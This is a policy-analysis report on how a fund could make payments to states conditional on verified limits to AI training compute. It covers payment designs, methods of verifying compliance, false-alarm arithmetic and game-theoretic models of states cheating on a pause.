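# Conditional compensation for limits on AI training: tranches, escrow, clawback and suspension

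## Why states might be paid to limit AI training, and on what terms

Under conditional compensation for a training limit, a fund or a group of states pays another state for holding back its AI development, and the money depends on evidence that the recipient did so. A training limit caps the computation used to train one AI model; in its strictest form, it halts all training runs above the cap. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The measure is popular because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and because the specialised chips that supply it are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

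A state that accepts such a cap gives up income and possibly power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the negotiating governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. If the limit took one percentage point a year off the growth of a $1 trillion economy, output would be about $10 billion lower in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $30 billion in the third, or $60 billion in all. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a government might ask for money, and possibly a lot of it, before it signs.

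No known treaty or fund pays states to limit AI training on these terms. Judging the idea therefore means relying on proposals for AI agreements, which mostly offer other inducements, and on older deals that paid governments to stop other activities.

### What a training limit would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has published a detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely.

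The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must notify the coalition's technical body in advance and give its staff access to the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement began, because many of them have public weights that can't be recalled.

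Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips the draft uses as its unit of computing power, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters would have to be kept in declared, monitored facilities. The ban would also cover training that developers had already done. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. A country with a serious AI industry would therefore have to stop work it already does.

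Other proposals would set the cap at different levels. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals and found suggested thresholds for regulation from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The threshold determines which states could claim a loss. A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would affect only a handful of countries, while a threshold of 10^21 would affect developers in many more.

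The size of the loss can also change after signing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also restrict research on algorithms and let the coalition revise the thresholds as it learns more. If negotiators fix the payment at signing, the recipient could end up bearing a larger loss than it agreed to without being paid more.

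### Inducements other than cash

Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign because they will come to fear superintelligence. A government that believes a training run could kill its citizens does not need to be paid to refrain from one. The draft offers reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and keeps economic sanctions in reserve.

Members get this access through the chip trade. Their sales of AI chips to one another carry a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial. Members may also keep running existing models if inspectors can verify what their chips are doing. A state that breaks the rules faces extra monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of its AI hardware. As a last resort, other members may sabotage or bomb the facilities involved.

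The appendices mention several payments, but none to a state for complying. Governments could buy chips from their owners, subsidise electricity for owners who move chips into monitored buildings, and buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. If the US government seized chips, it would owe their owners compensation under the Takings Clause of the Constitution. The commentary also raises the possibility of cash for whistleblowers, with the worry that other states would see it as paying citizens to betray their country. Members of the coalition's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay into the coalition's budget.

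The basic reason to attach conditions when a fund pays a state to limit AI training is that the state can keep the limit for a while and later break it. Buying chips is simpler, because the seller cannot train on a chip once the government buying it has it.

More than one draft prefers inducements in kind. Scholefield and colleagues list joint research laboratories, the sharing of AI resources and technology, and trade access for states that an international body has certified. Some of these inducements count as benefit sharing, which Dennis and Manning, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe as efforts to speed up international access to the economic and social benefits of AI. The motives they describe include inclusive growth and the technological self-determination of poorer countries, neither of which depends on the recipient having given anything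 up. A country with no AI programme could have a strong claim to share in the benefits but almost no claim to compensation, since it loses so little by accepting the limit.

Chips are an awkward reward for a state that promises not to train large models, because it would need chips to break the promise. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern about chip-making equipment. They drop the presumption of approval for it, even between members, because a country might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. Cash carries less of this risk, and a fund can pay it in any amount and stop payments within a day. But cash doesn't remove the risk, because a government could spend it on a secret data centre.

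### Where things stand in December 2026

The most ambitious recent plan, *AI 2040* (July 2026) by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes something close to a payment. In its scenario, subtitled "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other countries follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI later produces.

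That share of future wealth is the nearest thing in these proposals to conditional compensation, but Alexander mentions no schedule of payments and no rule for a state that breaks the limit while drawing its share. He calls the offer a nice gesture and thinks it is not strictly necessary, because no country besides the two leaders can do much with AI. If he is right, money matters little to whether a limit holds. But he seems too quick to dismiss countries that make essential chips or equipment, or that could build a large programme within a few years. Plan A itself aims to bring such countries into the agreement eventually, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

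Critics have focused more on the politics than on the engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification cannot determine why either state should keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Finke raises a similar worry about a pessimistic case in which the signatories cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure. In that case, only minor material factors hold the great powers to the deal, and their main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to their reputation. A series of payments would add a material reason to comply, renewed each time a payment fell due. The sums would have to be enormous to count for much against a possible military advantage for the United States or China, but they might not have to be for a middle-sized state.

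Outside the scenarios, talk of slowing down has so far produced promises by companies. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms had made by mid-September 2026. These commitments have no stated penalties and do not bind governments, and no accompanying fund to compensate states is publicly known. When people do discuss the cost of stopping, the money would usually go to shareholders. For example, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who wanted governments to dismantle the chip industry conceded that compensating the companies would be expensive.

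### Compensation, reward and penalty

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical case in which a fund (the payer) promises a state (the recipient) $12 billion over three years for keeping a limit on AI training. A payment of $1 billion falls due at the end of each quarter. Verified compliance means that an agreed body has found, to an agreed standard of evidence, that the state kept the limit during that quarter.

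Compensation, reward and penalty mean different things, though people use the words interchangeably when discussing payments to states that limit AI training. Compensation covers a state's loss, so the loss determines its size. A state receives a reward for complying, and the reward should be just large enough to make compliance worthwhile, which may be more or less than the loss. A penalty leaves a state worse off because it violated the agreement.

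A single payment can compensate a state, reward it for complying, and penalize it for breaking the limit. Suppose the limit costs the state $700 million a quarter in lost business. The $1 billion covers that loss and leaves $300 million. Because the fund pays only for verified compliance, the whole $1 billion also rewards the state for keeping the limit. Once the finance ministry has budgeted for the next payment, losing it has the same effect as a fine.

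An agreement can serve some of these functions but not others, depending on its terms. If the fund handed over all $12 billion on the day of signing, with no conditions, the state would be fully compensated but would have no financial reason to keep the limit afterwards. A treaty with heavy fines and no payments might deter members from cheating, but it would give a doubtful government no reason to join.

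Whether the parties see the money as compensation or as a reward also matters in a dispute. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse the state of breaking the limit, and the fund withholds $1 billion. A government that sees the money as compensation will treat the missing payment as a debt, because it bore the cost of the limit all quarter. But if the fund thinks it is rewarding proven compliance, it will believe it owes nothing until it has the proof. Another difficulty with compensation is that someone has to estimate what the state would have earned from models it never trained. The state knows most about this and has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

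### Where the money is when a violation comes to light

The four common ways to attach the condition differ mainly in who holds the money when inspectors find a violation. Suppose that inspectors in the example find one in the fifth quarter, before the fifth payment. Four of the fund's twelve promised payments have fallen due, so $4 billion belongs to past quarters and $8 billion to the fifth and later quarters.

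| Design | Who holds the money at stake | What the finding does |
|---|---|---|
| Tranches | The fund | The fifth $1 billion stays where it is; each later payment waits for its own verification |
| Suspension | The fund | The fund stops the fifth payment and those after it, up to $8 billion, until the state restores compliance or the deal ends |
| Escrow | A third party, such as a bank | The third party holds back or returns up to $8 billion that the fund deposited at the start |
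| Clawback | The state | The fund tries to recover some or all of the $4 billion it has already paid |

Tranches and suspension differ in what happens when inspectors cannot tell whether a state has complied, although the table shows the fund holding the unpaid money in both cases. The fund releases a tranche only after inspectors find that the state complied, so the state receives nothing for an inconclusive quarter. Under suspension, the fund keeps paying on schedule until someone establishes a violation, so the state is still paid in full for an inconclusive quarter.

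Holding the money protects whoever holds it. A fund that has not yet paid does not have to recover money from a violator, but the state has to trust that the fund will still exist and be willing to pay in the third year. Clawback shifts the risk to the fund. The state already has the money and may have spent it, so the fund's recovery depends on the cooperation of a government that has just broken its word, or on assets that a court can reach. Under escrow, neither side holds the money and both rely on a third party. Negotiators can also combine designs, for instance by paying in tranches and keeping a right of clawback over the last few.

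The draft by Scher and colleagues includes rough in-kind equivalents of clawback and suspension. The coalition claws back a benefit when it makes a violator surrender its AI hardware, and members suspend one when they stop selling it chips. Taking away chips directly reduces a state's capacity to train AI, whereas taking away money leaves that capacity intact.

The state in the example can restart training at any point. With eight payments left, it could lose up to $8 billion by doing so, which is the reason for making the money conditional. But by then the fund has shown that it will pay $1 billion a quarter for restraint, and it also has something to lose if the restraint ends. The state could threaten to resume its large runs unless the next payment is $2 billion. The question for every design is whether the condition gives the recipient a stronger reason to comply or more leverage to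 ask for more money.

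## What it means to verify compliance with a training limit

Before the fund in the example pays out $1 billion, someone has to make a finding about what the state did that quarter. Inspectors could make a positive finding by counting the chips the state declared, checking what those chips were doing, and concluding that none took part in a forbidden training run. They could also look for signs of forbidden training anywhere in the country and report that they found none. The two findings sound alike, so a treaty drafter could easily write "no violation detected" where the fund meant "compliance verified".

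*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the same two tasks. Inspectors must establish that a state's declarations are correct and that they are complete, meaning that the state has no undeclared data centres and makes no undeclared use of the declared ones. Correctness is easier to check because inspectors can work through a list of chips, whereas they have no list of undeclared sites. If they search a hundred buildings and find nothing, there could still be an undeclared site elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) counts this asymmetric burden of proof among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

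A government that decides to cheat will probably do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification system as only as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in undeclared ones, the fund should expect them to catch about 30% of deliberate violations.

A quarter without an alarm is weak evidence of compliance if inspectors miss most violations. Suppose that 2% of recipient states cheat in a given quarter, and that inspectors catch 30% of the states that cheat and wrongly flag 5% of those that comply. These rates are assumptions, since there is no AI agreement in which to measure them. If inspectors raise no alarm, the fund's confidence that a given state complied rises only from 98% to 98.5%. For a state with a 20% chance of cheating, it rises from 80% to 84%. A clause that paid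 whenever inspectors detected no violation would pay 70% of the states that cheat.

### What inspectors could check, and how soon

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews existing rules based on training computation, including the EU's AI Act, and finds that they all rely on figures that developers report themselves. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for the more ambitious hardware methods range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

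The wait depends heavily on the check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the feasibility of dozens of methods and estimated how long each would take to develop:

| Check | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
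| Limiting connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips remotely | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring hardware attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

These estimates date from November 2024, but the harder methods are still not ready. In June 2026, Scher wrote in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that checks on how chips are used still need significant research and development.

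**Location of chips.** Inspectors could visit declared data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the registry, and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. This could start almost immediately, according to the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspection effective but costly, and best kept for high-risk cases. A cheaper method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers, but Scher and Thiergart think the chips need better protection against tampering before states can rely on it.

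New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. For chips already in use, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not always show which building it is in, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers facilities holding only 15% of the chips.

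**Use of declared data centres.** Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips were used for. In one method, the operator keeps a detailed log of each training run, including copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors pick segments at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a newer technique that provides raw evidence of what a declared cluster did. Inspectors would still have to compare that evidence with the state's declarations and the rules. IFP, a US think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would at least show which of these methods work together in practice.

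A low cap leaves little room for error in this accounting. By the draft treaty's figures, a training run at its cap of 10^24 FLOP uses 32 chip-years, the work of one H100 for 32 years. A state with 10,000 declared H100s has 2,500 chip-years available each quarter, so inspectors would have to account for about 99% of that time to rule out a single run at the cap. With 100,000 H100s, the share rises to almost 99.9%. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors, such as power meters, to suit agreements that can tolerate significant error, so these sensors are probably too imprecise to verify a cap this low.

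Inspectors can avoid most of this accounting if the chips are physically unable to join a large run. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, but a few dozen chips can serve an existing model to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, with perhaps 128 in each group, so that a state could keep earning money from models it already has. The groups would have to be smaller under a cap of 10^24 operations, which 128 H100s would reach in three months. Progress in training across separate sites could also make slowing the connections less effective. Inspectors can also verify that chips are switched off, but the state then loses all income from them.

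More access can make up for immature verification technology. If the state let inspectors read the code running on the chips, they could classify much of the chips' work today. Governments and companies guard that code closely, but some might let inspectors read it for $1 billion a quarter.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider detecting undeclared facilities the weakest part of verification, as does Scher. Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors could usually detect a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide it, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Governments can already use intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to look for such sites, but it is unclear how well these would work.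 Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verification system can rely mainly on searching for secret data centres, and would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory.

An undeclared site matters more when the cap is low. A site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, but it would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the cap in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is therefore much easier to verify, but it permits more powerful models.

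Scher catalogues 28 ways to verify restrictions on research like those in the draft treaty. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and signed statements from employees would be straightforward to set up. Automated review of an organisation's code would need more work, because inspectors must be sure that they have the right code and that the AI reviewing it is reliable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research, which makes interviews seem manageable. However, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. As AI systems take over more of the research, there will also be fewer people to interview.

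A fund could reasonably make its payments depend on a state admitting interviewers and protecting whistleblowers, since inspectors can confirm both. It would be unwise to make them depend on a finding that no one in the country did forbidden research.

### Turning the evidence into a finding

A yes-or-no finding is easy to tie to a payment, but inspectors would have to classify every doubtful quarter as compliant or non-compliant, and with $1 billion at stake they would face heavy pressure in close cases. A graded finding, with payment in proportion to the chip time a state accounts for, seems fairer, but it would treat a possible serious violation as a small shortfall. If the state with 10,000 H100s accounted for 96% of its chip time in a quarter, the fund might pay it 96% of the money, but the missing 4% would be 100 chip-years, enough for three runs at the draft treaty's cap.

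Three possible findings would work better: compliance shown, compliance not shown, and violation shown. Missing records would lead to a finding of compliance not shown, which could delay a payment without anyone being accused of cheating. The state should have to show that it complied, because it controls the chips and the records. Whoever alleges a violation should have to meet a higher standard of proof, because the accusation could end the agreement.

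It would be safer for negotiators to tie payments to specified evidence than to a level of confidence. The standard could require, for example, that inspectors find every chip in a random sample of a stated size and confirm the use of a stated share of chip time. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept, but in the example above, the fund was 98% confident before anyone inspected anything. A trusted state could therefore meet a 90% standard without any inspection.

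The fund should not decide whether the evidence is sufficient, since it saves $1 billion each time it rejects a claim. Governments have often accepted a similar conflict of interest in past agreements. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, the figure was 53%, while a body created by the treaty inspected in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%. Inspectors from such bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties themselves (Uppsala University, 2026). This suggests monitoring chips continuously, with on-site visits as a backstop.

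In *Part III* of a series on secure chip hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international body that would keep a registry of chips, factories and data centres. National intelligence agencies would report suspected violations to it. Their reports would help the body find undeclared sites, but an agency might refuse to reveal how it learned of one, and the accused state could hardly answer evidence it had not seen. A tip should be enough to start an inspection, but the body should need its own evidence before it declares a violation.

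The parties also need a procedure for disagreements. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or organisation, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. The enforcing parties could also impose part of a penalty, to discourage repeated violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. A standing commission of experts from both sides could settle many cases at the first step, as such commissions have done in arms control. If the commission could not settle a case, an arbitration panel that neither the fund nor the state controls could decide whether the money is due.

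All of this takes time, and if a payment falls due on the last day of a quarter, inspectors have none left to check the final weeks. Baker and colleagues estimate that making a check several times faster usually costs about that many times as much. Weekly checks would therefore cost roughly thirteen times as much as quarterly ones. Paying each quarter's money 60 days late would be cheaper. At 5% interest, the delay would cost the state about $8 million on a $1 billion payment, which the fund could add to the payment. Other governments may need to know about a possible violation much sooner, so inspectors should alert them before anyone decides about the money.

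### How often an alarm would be wrong

If an alarm automatically cuts off payments, neither side can dispute or delay the cut-off, but an honest state can lose money to a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate each quarter, an honest state has an 18.5% chance (1 − 0.95^4) of at least one false alarm in a year, and a 46% chance over the three years of the example. If the first alarm ended the payments for good, an honest state would collect on average only about $8.7 billion of the $12 billion.

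This calculation treats each quarter as independent. In practice, the cause of a false alarm, such as an unusual type of chip that the sensors misread, might persist. Some honest states would then face repeated alarms, while others would have none.

The chance that a particular alarm is correct is lower than most people would guess. Take 1,000 quarterly checks, with the rates assumed earlier:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
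|---|---|---|---|
| State cheated | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| State complied | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

Only 6 of the 55 alarms, or about 11%, are correct. Honest states outnumber cheats by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the cheats do. If cheating were more common, at 20% of states, 60% of alarms would be correct. An alarm should therefore count for more against a state that inspectors already had reason to suspect.

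A second review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that reviewers clear 90% of the honest states that come before them and confirm 90% of the real violations. They would confirm about 5 of the 49 false alarms and 5.4 of the 6 correct ones, so slightly more than half of the confirmed findings would be correct. An honest state's risk of a wrongful finding would fall from 18.5% to about 2% a year, while the share of cheats caught would fall only from 30% to 27%.

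The review only helps this much if its errors are independent of the first check's. Reviewers who recheck the same power readings will probably repeat the same mistake, so a suspicious reading should lead to a different kind of check, such as a site visit or a re-run of the logged work. Even with an independent review, nearly half of the confirmed findings would be wrong at these rates. A third check, equally good and also independent, would raise the correct share to about 91%.

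Without the review, an honest state loses an average of $50 million a quarter to false alarms, even if each alarm costs it only one payment. The review reduces that average to $5 million, plus the $8 million in interest if the fund does not cover the delay. It is reasonable for an alarm to put a payment on hold automatically, but the state should not lose the money until a review has confirmed the violation.

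### A state that complied but refused an inspection

Suppose that in the fifth quarter inspectors ask to enter a data centre on a military base. The state refuses because the building also holds intelligence files. The state has kept to the training limit, but the inspectors cannot know that.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any facility in a member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. But no government has ever requested one, as Scher points out, so the rule offers little guidance on what happens when a state refuses. Baker and colleagues say an agreement could either presume that a state that refuses is hiding a violation or treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

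Presuming that a state is cheating because it refuses an inspection would often be a mistake. If 2% of states cheat, and 60% of cheats and 20% of honest states would refuse, only about 6% of the states that refuse are cheating. But the fund cannot ignore refusals, because then every cheat would refuse, and inspectors could no longer make a positive finding about any building that a government chose to call secret.

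The sensible finding is that the state has not shown compliance. The fund would hold the fifth payment and give the state a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to offer other evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests methods that reveal less, including tamper-detecting power meters and neutral data centres that the parties build and secure together. Inspectors might also accept the state switching the cluster off, if they could confirm from outside the secret area that it was drawing no power. That would show compliance in the current quarter, but not what the chips did in the previous one.

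If the state offers nothing adequate in time, it should lose the $1 billion for that quarter, even though it complied. This is harsh, but the state knew the terms when it signed, and it can still decide that the secrets in the building are worth more than the payment. The fund should not add a penalty for cheating or recover earlier payments, because nobody has shown that the state cheated. If the state refuses again the next quarter, the fund should withhold that payment too, and inspectors would have good reason to examine the rest of the country more closely.

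## How a conditional payment changes the choice between complying and cheating

A government offered money to limit AI training has two decisions to make. It will join the agreement only if it gains more inside it than outside (the participation condition). Once inside, it will keep the limit only if it gains more by complying than by secretly breaking the limit (the compliance condition). A payment can satisfy the participation condition without helping to satisfy the compliance condition.

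Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, failed to secure either participation or compliance. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but by 2005 had emissions about 30% above its target. Barrett adds that a treaty must secure both while still requiring real cuts, because a treaty that asks for little can easily get both. China and India took part in Kyoto, but it did not require them to reduce anything. A fund for AI restraint could likewise report perfect compliance with a cap that no recipient would have reached for years.

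### A pause between two countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out both conditions for a pause between two AI powers. One country leads and the other is six months behind. Under the agreement both stop improving their AI systems and carry on with safety research, but either could restart in secret. Each country faces four possible outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Value |
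|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival races ahead | S | 0.6 |

Gan builds these values, in arbitrary units, from assumptions about what governments care about. Survival is worth 1 and control over advanced AI is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and waiting reduces it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

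Without inspectors, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Inspectors change this if they find a breakout early enough for the rival to restart its own programme. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the chance that inspectors catch it in time, cheating is worth (1 − q)T + qR on average, and a country will comply when C is at least that much. Rearranging gives the compliance condition:

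q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%

This threshold is low because a country that cheats successfully gains only 0.7 over keeping the pause, while one that is caught loses 1.5. Inspectors could therefore deter a country from cheating even if they would miss two breakouts in three.

But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Countries that want inspectors to stop breakouts, and not just make them worse on average than complying, need a higher detection rate. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both countries will race, even with inspectors in place, if each expects the other to cheat.

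### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

The chance that inspectors catch a breakout in time depends on how hard they look and how long they have. Gan measures their effort as m, the monthly rate at which they would discover a breakout in progress. With a response window of w months, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that is not advancing. A 32% chance of timely detection then takes a rate of only 0.032 a month, which means discovery would take 31 months on average.

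The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats in month 24 starts from the same AI systems as one that cheats on the first day, but it has sixteen times the computing power and catches up in less than half the time. Inspectors have to work harder to make up for the lost time:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for inspections |
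|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The participation condition now limits how much inspection the countries will fund. Each pays 27m for inspections, where m is the number of findings a month, and will stay only while 2.5 − 27m is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. So neither will fund more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need a window of at least 6.89 months to deter a breakout, and the follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. A higher rate could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

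The date depends heavily on Gan's inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost means the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, the date falls to month 10.9. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one way such a delay could arise. If the limit is built into the chips, a cheat may have spent months secretly finding a way around it, and the other side may then need longer to disable the restrictions on its own chips.

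By this reckoning, the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would outlast its own support unless something in the terms changed.

### Adding a payment

Gan's model has no payments in it. The extension that follows is this report's own.

Let b be a payment to one of the countries, in the same units as the other values, and let r be the share of it that the country loses if inspectors catch it cheating. An unconditional payment has r = 0 and a fully conditional one has r = 1. In practice, r depends on how much of the money the country still cannot access when inspectors catch it.

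A country that complies gets C + b. A successful cheat gets T + b, because the fund doesn't know that anything is wrong. A cheat who is caught gets R + (1 − r)b. Compliance is the better choice when

C + b ≥ (1 − q)(T + b) + q(R + (1 − r)b)

Most of the payment cancels out, since honest countries and successful cheats both collect it. Only the part that a caught cheat loses remains:

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R + rb)

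If the fund cannot withhold or recover any of the payment (r = 0), the threshold stays at 32%, however large the payment. If it can withhold or recover all of it (r = 1), a payment of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 26%, and a payment of 1 lowers it to 22%. If it can withhold or recover only half of a payment of 1, the threshold is 26%, so the fund pays twice as much for the same deterrence as a fully recoverable payment of 0.5.

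An unconditional payment can still persuade a country to join, because it raises the value of membership from C to C + b. But it may attract countries that would rather race. Suppose a country values the pause at 0.8 and expects 1.0 from a race. It would not join without payment, but an unconditional 0.5 would bring it in if inspections were cheap. No detection rate could then deter it from cheating, since getting caught would only return it to the race it preferred, and it would keep the money. If the 0.5 were fully conditional, catching 89% of breakouts would deter it, though inspectors probably could not catch that many.

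Research on climate payments also favours paying after the fact. Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2019), in *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation*, modelled countries that repeatedly pay others to cut emissions, with no court to enforce the deal. Paying up front required the largest transfers, and paying on results required the smallest whenever it worked. Paying on results could fail where a country first had to make a costly investment, because the country might invest too little and forgo the payment.

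Economists have long used the same reasoning about wages. In a model by Shapiro and Stiglitz, which Acemoglu (2024) sets out in *Efficiency Wages*, an employer cannot always tell whether a worker is shirking, so it pays enough to make the job worth keeping. The less often it would catch a shirker, the higher the wage has to be. A fund that pays for restraint can likewise make up for weaker inspection with larger payments.

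That trade is attractive when inspections are slightly too weak. Inspectors who would catch 30% of breakouts within the response window fall just short of Gan's threshold, and a fully conditional payment of about 0.13 would make up the difference. But paying more in order to cut inspections would be a mistake, because at a detection rate of 22%, a government that the money failed to deter would succeed 78% of the time. The payment is better used as a margin of safety on top of the best monitoring the parties can afford.

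### How large the payment would have to be

In Gan's units, a payment of 0.5 is a third of the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating instead of racing. The $12 billion in this report's example would therefore equal 0.5 only for a state that valued the agreement at $36 billion. For a state that valued it at $300 billion, $12 billion would be worth 0.06 and would lower the required detection rate from 32% to 31%.

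The value of a successful breakout, T, matters even more. If T is 10 instead of 3.2, inspectors have to catch 83% of breakouts when there is no payment, and a fully conditional payment of 1 lowers this only to 75%. The payment would have to be about 14.6 to bring the threshold back to 32%, nearly ten times what the country gains from cooperating.

Some governments may well see the stakes this way. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race which might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. A government that expects such a monopoly will not give up its chance to win it for any sum a fund is likely to raise. This is true even if the government is wrong about the monopoly, because deterrence depends on what it thinks a breakout is worth.

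A conditional payment is more useful where the rival's threat to restart is weak. Gan's threshold depends on that threat, which the rival will carry out only if racing is better for it than waiting. Racing is better with the values in the table, by 1.0 to 0.6. But Gan also tries the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The rival, here the leader, would then rather wait than race, so a cheat who is caught faces no credible threat of a race until about six months of safety research have made one more survivable.

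If the rival would not respond to cheating, the lost payment is the only penalty left, and compliance requires a detection rate q of at least (T − C) / rb. With the original values for T and C, that is 70% for a fully conditional payment of 1 and 35% for a payment of 2. These rates are hard to achieve, but the threat to stop paying is credible, unlike the threat of a race, because a fund saves money when it stops paying, while a rival that restarts training endangers itself.

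### Honest states that lose the money

So far, only cheats have lost the payment. Suppose that an honest state also loses it with probability f, because of a sensor fault or a misread log. Suppose too that the rival does not restart over a false alarm. An honest state now expects to lose frb, and the condition becomes

q(T − R) + (q − f)rb ≥ T − C

The payment deters cheating only to the extent that cheats lose it more often than honest states do. If honest states wrongly lose it 5% of the time (f = 5%), a fully conditional payment of 1 lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating to 23%, only slightly above the 22% needed if they never lose it.

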